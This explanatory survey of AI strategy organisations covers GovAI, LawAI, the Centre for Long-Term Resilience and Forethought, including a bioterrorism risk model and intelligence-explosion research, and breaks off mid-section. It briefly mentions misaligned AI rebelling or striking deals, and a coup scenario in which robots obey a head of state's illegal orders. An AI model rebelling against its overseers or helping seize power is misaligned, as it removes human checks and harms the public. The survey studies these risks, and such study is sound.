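# Who works on advanced AI strategy: the main organisations, their research and their positions

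## What AI strategy is and how the field began

AI strategy is research into which goals and courses of action make sense as artificial intelligence becomes very capable. Researchers in universities, nonprofits, think tanks, government institutes and AI companies try to establish what governments, developers and funders should aim for, ideally before those actors have to choose. Much of the work concerns the possible future development of AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The field was tiny until recently. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, a January 2022 overview on the web forum of effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good), estimated that around 60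 people were working on AI governance out of concern for the very long term.

AI strategy deals with questions such as whether the United States should seek an agreement with China on superintelligence. Alignment is the technical effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, which includes training a model to tell the truth about its own work. Everyday AI policy deals with questions such as what a disclosure rule should say, including which incidents a company must report, to whom, and within how many days. The answers depend on one another. If nobody can train an honest model, the case for an agreement with China gets stronger. Neither country could check the other's compliance with that agreement without some form of disclosure.

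The border with technical work is fairly clear. In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that AI safety focuses on how people build AI, while AI governance focuses on the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. Strategy and governance are harder to separate. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) collects rival definitions, and one for "AI strategy research" is almost word for word Dafoe's definition of AI governance, the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. In practice, strategy is more about what to aim for, and governance is more about the rules, institutions and practices that could get there.

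### From research to rules

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* describes the work as a sequence of stages. Strategy research identifies high-level goals, and tactics research turns a goal into a plan. Policy development turns the plan into a specific, precisely worded proposal that an official or a company could adopt. Advocates work out who should put the proposal to whom, and when. Civil servants or company staff then carry out the policy.

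The windfall clause is one plan to weaken the incentive for companies to race each other to advanced AI. A company promises in advance to share the gains from advanced AI widely, which gives it less reason to cut corners to get there first. Somebody would still have to set the profit level at which the promise takes effect, draft the contract, choose which company to approach first, and find people inside it willing to sign. A subtle loophole in the drafting can make the whole effort useless. Researchers also adjust their ideas as advocates learn what ministers will not consider. One commenter on the overview doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from research to implementation.

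The goals depend on facts that nobody has settled. If AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution is close, slowly training a large body of experts is a poor plan. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few actors will matter, and most of the value lies in influencing them. If most of the danger comes from misaligned AI agents, the people to reach are whoever builds such agents first. In a companion review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas calls these facts "strategic parameters". Some are technical, such as how hard alignment is; others concern who will build the systems, or when and how a law could work. Maas traces different approaches to different views of these parameters, so it makes sense to look for an organisation's forecast before judging its proposals.

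### From a mailing list to an Oxford institute

In the 1990s the Extropy Institute ran an email list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists as members the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the engineer Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who found the list as a teenager. They argued about the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would take over invention. Some of their threads already resembled AI strategy. In a debate over when the Singularity would come, Finney (1998) suggested that people might still predict a few simple things about minds far smarter than their own, much as ants do with humans.

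The mood was impatient. Around 1998, Yudkowsky called reaching the Singularity quickly "the Interim Meaning of Life", in a passage that Justen reprints in *A guide to the AI tribes*. In March 1999, the announcement of a new list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, invited people who shared this goal to pool advice and resources.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces the purposes stated in its tax filings, which changed considerably. At first the purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. By 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to raise humanity's odds of surviving future technology. In 2013, when the institute took its new name, the purpose became ensuring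 that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such a system only "as necessary". Yudkowsky had realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and after that, building one quickly no longer seemed obviously good.

The institute's early influence aided AI development as well as encouraging caution. According to Justen, Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel at a party after the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel made the first major investment in the company within weeks.

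These ideas gained an academic base in 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Its first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and it turned to AI partly by accident. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI got out of hand and became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers also produced one of the field's first formal results, a model of several teams racing to build advanced AI. When the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to spend less time on safety, because that time would let its rivals get ahead.

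At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. By then its relations with the university were poor. Getting one small, already approved grant into the institute's account had taken 308 emails. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who was on the losing side of the dispute, blames "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy and warns readers that his history is not unbiased. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had already left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

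### Money and an agenda

Money was short for most of this period. Large-scale philanthropic funding began in 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a major priority. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had publicly explained in 2012 why he would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. Four years later, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which he defined as AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

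He argued that the stakes were higher than in any other cause he had looked at, even after a heavy discount for uncertainty, and that few funders were paying for work on the risks. He also argued that useful work could already be done, which had been his main doubt, since research on a technology decades away could easily be futile. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, and he worried that publicity could bring premature regulation. One gap he listed was close to a description of AI strategy. It was for institutions with policy expertise that would work through different scenarios and recommend how governments, companies and researchers should react in each.

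The biggest early grant went to technical work. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to help launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, out of about $7.5 million for the whole cause by then, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). FHI received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 donation was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but the hiring freezes left much of it unspent.

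The field now had funding but needed a list of research questions. Dafoe (2017) called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" in a talk, and in August 2018 he published the agenda that many later researchers started from. It opens with a scenario in which a leading lab concludes that one big push, lasting six to 24 months, would probably give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or AI research itself. Dafoe asks what the lab should do, and what advice others should give to it or its government.

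Dafoe divided the work into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI can do, when, and from what inputs, much as a city planner needs to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics includes what could start a race between countries and how they might get out of one, and he likened it to the contest between developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance is what everyone would build if they could cooperate, like the city's master plan. He named four routes to catastrophe: totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone trades what they care about for competitive strength. He also claimed that the right institutions are close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four, though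 someone who thinks alignment is the hard part would dispute that they are close to sufficient.

The agenda had few readers at first. While it was still in draft, Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*) that almost a dozen people at his Oxford centre were working on such problems. The centre, now the independent GovAI, credits the agenda with helping to define the field. Sandberg agrees, but both judgements come from the circle that produced the agenda.

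### 2023 and the three camps

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and GPT-4's in 2023 brought the argument to a mass audience. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had funded safety research since 2015, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut the work down. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Unlike the letter, the statement asked for no particular action, so signing it committed the companies to little.

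Justen, who works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, says that the safety camp grew well beyond its original group as a result and took on new concerns, such as job loss and the concentration of power. Justen says it also drew criticism from two sides.

One was the ethics camp, which grew separately in the mid-2010s out of research on bias in systems already in use, including work in 2016 on racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 amid controversy, and Margaret Mitchell are among its best-known figures. They and their allies asked why speculative disasters were getting attention when present harms were not. Both camps distrust unaccountable AI companies, but they differ over which harms deserve money and attention first, and the ethics camp suspects that talk of extinction is a distraction.

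The accelerationists and the safety camp are more closely related than either side likes to admit. Max More, a leading Extropian, told Roots of Progress that he had devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary principle, the rule that new technology should wait for evidence of safety. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, emerged on Twitter in late 2022 with a similar attitude. Its founder presented the spread of intelligence as a tendency built into physics, and the investor Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version. Its followers say that delay leads to deaths that better technology would prevent, that incumbents use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals, and that governments will abuse any power over AI. Like the early Yudkowsky, they expect AI to transform everything and want it soon, but they do not accept the argument that later changed his mind about where an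 uncontrolled superintelligence would lead.

### Five questions to ask of any organisation

Camps are a coarse way to sort organisations. Even within the safety camp, some people see Anthropic as the cautious developer the world needs, while others see it as hypocritical. Sorting organisations by their answers to five questions works better.

1. What does it most want to prevent or achieve? Dafoe's four dangers can pull against each other, since a government strong enough to stop a race might also be strong enough to become a tyranny.
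2. How soon does it expect AI that outperforms people? An organisation that expects it within a few years has little use for plans that take twenty.
3. What does it want done about pace? Some want to go faster. Others want pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of development at the frontier, or a halt, an enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI.
4. Whom does it try to persuade? A paper for other researchers, a briefing for a minister and a book for the public need different evidence and different allies.
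5. Who pays? In its early years FHI took on less relevant research to cover its bills. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grants freed it to choose its own questions, and made it dependent on a funder that already shared its view of the problem.

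## The Centre for the Governance of AI: policy research and training

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research and trains people for jobs in AI governance. Allan Dafoe founded it at Yale in 2016, and it became an Oxford centre in 2018, the year he published his research agenda. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it was founded on the premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, which was speculative at the time. He thinks the transformation has now begun, and that governments and companies lack basic information about it and staff who understand it, both of which GovAI tries to supply.

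GovAI does not campaign for a slower or faster pace of AI development. Garfinkel asks how decision-makers can get valuable AI developed quickly and adopted widely while protecting the public from harms such as job losses and threats to national security. In a mid-2026 job advertisement, *Head of US Policy*, GovAI describes its staff as "honest brokers" who help policymakers make well-informed decisions and do not argue for predetermined conclusions. Its reports represent their authors' views, not the organisation's, so most of what it publishes on pacing is the opinion of individual researchers.

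### A fast-growing institute

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff and fellows and about 20% on premises, including fitting out a new London office. The rest paid for lawyers and other contractors, events and travel. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors funded the institute. It had around 30 full-time staff at the start of 2025 and 40 at the end. By late November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 people. A little under half are researchers, many on one-year visiting posts, and the others mainly run the fellowships, hire people and run the offices.

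In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London, closer to officials and companies. It ran its first Washington fellowship that October. By mid-2026 it had six researchers on US policy and hoped to build a Washington staff of dozens, but it said its largest constraint was the lack of someone to lead that work.

GovAI's research covers much more than catastrophe. One team studies how AI companies manage risk, and another works on threat modelling, tracing step by step how somebody could use AI to do harm. Others study regulation, the economics of AI, US policy and AI agents. In one randomised trial that GovAI reports, AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates and found the totals about the same.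 This suggests that American companies are building in the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies or a wish to hedge against delays at home. By late 2026 GovAI had added military uses of AI and the rivalry between the United States and China to its subjects.

### From a laboratory test to a death toll

AI companies test whether their models can help with dangerous biology. A typical result is that people with access to the AI model completed more of a task than people with only the internet. An official can't tell from such a result how many lives are at stake. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a simple model to estimate this number from such results. Luca Righetti started GovAI's threat modelling team, and the report is a good example of its work.

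He considered only the risk that an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He left out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax. There are few past attacks to extrapolate from, and by one count biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. He therefore broke the path to an epidemic into steps and estimated each one from case studies, comparable events in other fields, interviews and surveys.

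His main scenario begins with two hypothetical test results. In the first, AI helps more people with a STEM bachelor's degree make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, raising the share who succeed by 10 percentage points (for example, from 1% to 11%). In the second, AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that judges appointed by the US national security community score at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams using only the internet averaged 3.5.

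The first four of the model's six numbers differ between groups of people. The table gives before and after figures for any estimate that AI changes.

| Righetti's estimates | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
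| Share of those who could also avoid being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Multiplying down each column and adding the three results gives about a 0.8% chance of an attempt in a given year before AI help. The fifth number is the chance that a released virus "takes off" and kills more than 10,000 people, which Righetti puts at 20%. Multiplying 0.8% by 20% gives 0.16%, and the same calculation with AI help gives 1.1%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05% (rounded to 1.0% in his abstract), differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations that draw each number from a range.

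In a hand calculation, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI help, although they are by far the smallest group. After AI help, science graduates account for about 60% of it, because there are so many of them.

It also shows how much of the increase a laboratory trial would measure. If only the science graduates' success rate changes, from 1% to 11%, the annual risk reaches just under 0.5%. The rest of the rise assumes that AI also helps PhDs and people without science degrees, and that more people try once they know they are likelier to succeed. Righetti doubled the rate of attempts outside the PhD group to reflect this last assumption. Without the doubling, the total would be about 0.7%. He acknowledges that such interactions are hard to measure, and argues that leaving them out could badly underestimate the danger. That seems right, but it means that even a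 perfectly run trial could leave a company unable to estimate the annual risk to within a factor of two.

The sixth number is how many people an epidemic kills. In the published results, average annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000, though nearly all years would have no epidemic. At $8.75 million per life, the value a US agency uses, the extra 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in the annual probability of an epidemic implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

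Righetti's stated assumption is higher, about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. At that figure, the same rise in probability would mean around 21,000 extra deaths a year. The gap probably arises because the headline figures are medians, the middle results of the simulations. A few enormous epidemics raise the average a lot but hardly move the median, so the expected value would be higher than 12,000. Such epidemics also raise the averages in the historical data. Most of the estimates he compared put average deaths per epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million, but the range falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill over 100 million people.

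### How sure anyone can be

Righetti's estimate of annual deaths with AI help is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. He paid six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to spend about five hours each checking the model and making their own estimates. Their median estimate for the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for annual deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000.

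Those medians are close to his own, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, and he accepts that this may have anchored them. The experts also expected AI to increase the death toll by less than he did, with their median rising only from 5,000 deaths to 7,000. On some inputs, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

They disagreed most about whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic. Most answers fell into two clusters, with little in between. Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. He understandably published less of his reasoning here because the subject is sensitive, but this means outsiders can't properly check one of the six numbers.

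Even an estimate this loose can rule out some responses. Righetti concludes that today's risk from lone attackers is well below other public health priorities, and that an AI model which passed both tests would justify specific safeguards, such as filters on its answers or the removal of dangerous material from its training data. He compares these safeguards to seatbelts, which made cars safer without a ban on cars. In a worse scenario, where AI also helps to discover new viruses, his estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year, mostly because he assumes that each epidemic kills four times as many people. He put his risk model online so that readers can change any number they disagree with.

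The tests may soon apply in practice. GovAI also worked on a larger forecasting study of biological risk, which found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

### Influence through advice

GovAI influences decisions partly by advising the people who make them. Markus Anderljung, then its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where he worked on the part covering models with systemic risk. The code sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Other staff advised the European Commission on which systems the Act covers, and GovAI lent researchers to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

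In 2025 GovAI also focused on company safety frameworks, the written policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Its researchers commented on the frameworks and helped policymakers understand them. For 2026 the risk management team planned to work largely on how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. GovAI has therefore helped to write a set of rules and to advise the companies that have to follow them. This is efficient because few people know the subject well, but it gives a small group a lot of influence.

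The effect of GovAI's advice is hard to judge. GovAI reports what its staff did, but its annual report contains little about which clauses of a code or framework would have been different without them. Some of the work is not public, because GovAI also writes analysis at the request of particular officials and companies.

### Influence through people

GovAI also trains people who then make the decisions themselves. Its main programme is a three-month fellowship in London or Washington. Fellows research a topic of their choice under a supervisor, attend seminars and meet potential employers. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows in Washington receive $21,000 and come from a range of political backgrounds. That range is useful because control of the government passes between parties.

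Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. The annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in Garfinkel's opening letter and 81 in the chapter on training. The second figure fits better with the rest of the report, which describes the plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%. If 81 is right, about one applicant in 220 got a place. More than 100 people a year now take part.

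About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship ends. Most of the others are in graduate school, in temporary posts or in other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60% figure is a weak measure of the fellowship's effect, because the programme picks one applicant in 220 and those people might well have found such jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. GovAI has, however, built its first full database of what its alumni do next.

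GovAI has alumni in the US Senate, the Department of War, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI and later worked at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI. Dafoe is a senior director at Google DeepMind.

GovAI has recently been training people for roles outside research as well. It says the field is short of managers, communicators and operations staff, and in summer 2026 it started a fellowship track for them. It now also offers would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders, because it sees "more important work to do than there are organizations to do it".

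### Advising the companies it studies

An institute that advises AI companies, studies them and sends its trainees to work for them has a conflict of interest. A researcher who wants a company to keep sharing its plans has a reason to criticise it gently, and so does a fellow who hopes to work there. When the advice is private, readers of a paper on safety frameworks cannot tell which of those frameworks its authors helped to improve.

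There is a good case for giving the advice anyway. The companies decide what goes into their frameworks, and a researcher who refuses to talk to them will probably understand the policies less well and have less chance of fixing them. GovAI's researchers have also published work that companies may not welcome. In a paper on how companies assess risk relative to their competitors, they raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model. In another, they set out how outsiders could check whether companies keep their commitments.

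According to its published statement on conflicts of interest, GovAI does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations and will not take money that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict must withdraw from the decision concerned, and those with a strong conflict must not offer an opinion on the decision either. The statement is out of date. It describes GovAI as a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted it until it became legally independent, and names Dafoe, who then worked at DeepMind, as chair of its advisory board. Dafoe is not on the present board of four, but he remains an affiliate, along with three other people at Google DeepMind.

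The rule on money is the strongest, although the word "currently" leaves room to change it. The rules on withdrawal cover people with two jobs. None of these rules deals with the more ordinary pressure on GovAI's people to stay on good terms with companies whose information or jobs they want. As a modest remedy, researchers could name in each paper any company it discusses that they have advised. The published criticism shows that advising companies has not silenced GovAI, but outsiders cannot now judge whether it has softened what GovAI publishes.

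### Two close neighbours

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) works in a similar way but specialises in law. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its staff grew from 20 to 28 during the year, and applications for its fellowships rose from 638 to 6,089. It drafts model laws, reviews bills and briefs legislators' staff. When the US Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, LawAI's lawyers pointed out that the proposal might break the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what a budget bill can contain.

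Its director, Christoph Winter, was a legal adviser to the European AI Office on the same part of the EU code that Anderljung helped to draft. Winter explains why officials turn to outsiders by pointing to the budget of the US government's centre for testing AI, which is roughly $10 million a year, about a twentieth of what Meta reportedly offered a single researcher.

LawAI promotes its own ideas more readily than GovAI does. One is law-following AI, which developers would build to refuse illegal actions. Winter recommended to the European Parliament that this be a legal requirement. Another is "radical optionality", which means that governments should acquire the information, staff and legal powers now that would let them act quickly later. LawAI favours this because governments may stifle useful technology if they regulate early, or lose control if they wait. People who disagree about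 how soon powerful AI will arrive can still support the idea, though someone who expects it within a year or two would say there is little time left to keep options open. LawAI also consults for industry, so it faces the same conflict as GovAI.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, overlaps with GovAI in its work on biology. One of its researchers, Richard Moulange, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to start taking their biology questions to AI agents, which will use a set of specialised biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language. If he is right, a single product could help with both laboratory work and discovering viruses, which Righetti treats as separate. Most of the specialised tools are open source and lack guardrails, so safeguards on the language model would address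 only part of the danger.

The three organisations work on the same subjects and have people in common. Righetti thanks Moulange in his acknowledgements. LawAI's director of research and two senior staff of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are GovAI affiliates, and the Centre has proposed projects for GovAI's fellows. Officials should therefore not treat agreement among the three about a risk as three independent opinions.

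## Forethought: preparing for very fast AI progress

Forethought is a small nonprofit that studies how to get through the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It prefers questions that few people work on yet, such as how to stop a president from using a robot army to seize power, or who should own the resources of space, while GovAI mostly works on rules that officials or companies could adopt soon.

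Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024, as they explained in *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*. Macrostrategy is research into what matters most for the long-run future. MacAskill used to teach moral philosophy at Oxford and, according to Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Davidson had worked on AI forecasts on Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team.

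Forethought is the main successor to FHI, the Oxford institute that closed in 2024. It compares its style to that of FHI and of Davidson's old team, which also no longer exists. One of its researchers, Fin Moorhouse, came from FHI, according to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Forethought covers as wide a range of subjects as FHI did, and its *Our research* page lists 83 pieces. In one, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to be averse to risk, so that a misaligned system would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a rebellion that would probably fail. Another puts the chance that the first mover in space gains a decisive strategic advantage at about 5%.

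Forethought depends heavily on a few donors, though no university faculty can freeze its hiring, as Oxford's did at FHI. Two wealthy donors funded its launch, and in the 12 months to late 2025 it raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million on 16 if it could raise more. Even the larger budget is less than half of what GovAI spent in 2025.

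Coefficient Giving recommends Forethought to other donors, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, does not fund it. Forethought said this was because it did not fit Good Ventures' "specific preferences at the moment", in the discussion of *Forethought has room for more funding*. It therefore raises most of its money from private donors who already share its outlook.

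Forethought's topics for 2026 included the character of AI models (for example, how a model should respond to someone who asks for help in gaining power), further work on coups, making deals with misaligned AI, and space. It has no single position on how fast AI should advance. Avi Parrack, one of its writers, argues that the United States can probably slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much AI compute. Parrack considers this more important than a lead of a few months.

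### A century of progress in a few years

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out Forethought's general view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and "grand challenges" that governments would have to face almost at once. These include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that AI keeps in power, a race to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

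A rough estimate of how many human researchers AI could match makes the idea sound less strange. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. In a test made up of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

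MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against concentrating on alignment and leaving the other problems to the aligned superintelligence that follows, because people cannot always delegate these problems. This is clearly right for some problems, such as preventing a coup, which could happen before the superintelligence is available to help. Their argument is weaker for questions such as how to divide up distant star systems, where waiting a few years would do little harm unless someone takes the resources first.

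### Software that speeds up its own improvement

The case for preparing now depends on whether the acceleration would happen. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, considers a world in which AI does all AI research but nobody adds any chips, so progress comes only from better software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

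The measure of the balance between the two is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After each doubling of efficiency, the next one needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. When *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and when it is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

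The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 119% | 111 months |

Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* could well be above 1, based on past data comparing the growth of research effort in a field with the growth in efficiency that followed. Their 2025 paper gave a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. Both later co-wrote a paper with Chan and colleagues that uses newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though the 90% intervals for two of them still include values below 1.

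The true value may be lower, because compute grew quickly over the same years and some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger machines. It may also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Researchers have no direct measure of effort, so the newer study counted the people who had published papers in a field.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Part of this speed comes from a questionable value in the data they used. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although the paper lists duplicated work as a reason to expect less than double. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the speed of progress and *r* stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after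 about 23 months. At *r* = 1.2 this takes about three years, and software would have to become a million times as efficient along the way. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. An *r* slightly above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration in theory, but not for the sudden jump that "explosion" suggests.

### The experiment bottleneck

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. If a company adds millions of AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers may be left waiting to run experiments.

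Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and they examined how far each company shifted from people to compute in response. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, automated AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage would eventually hold them back however many there were.

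In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the elasticity was 2.58, so an explosion was possible. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

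The data are not enough to choose between the two models. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they use for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong.

Time could be a bottleneck too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Eth and Davidson suggest ways around this, such as improving a finished model repeatedly. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought also published, shows that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the time for each trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*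 (2026) makes a distinction that *r* leaves out, between improvements that let a company run more AI researchers on each chip and those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. In that model, research tasks complement one another, so extra AI researchers help less as long as people still have to do some of the work.

Critics object that Forethought's estimates look too precise. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, complained in a comment that half of the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that others would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

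The criticism of the speed forecasts is fair, but the model has still been useful for identifying which facts matter. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Those figures would do more to settle the argument than another attempt to estimate *r* from old papers. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but the newest systems were probably approaching it.

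### Coups without soldiers

If one company's progress did accelerate like this, that company could pull far ahead of everyone else, and its leaders would have more power than any company's leaders have had before. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. The paper argues that AI able to replace these people could remove that check, even in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could happen.

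In the first, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army might rush to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The suppliers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, some of the robots would obey it.

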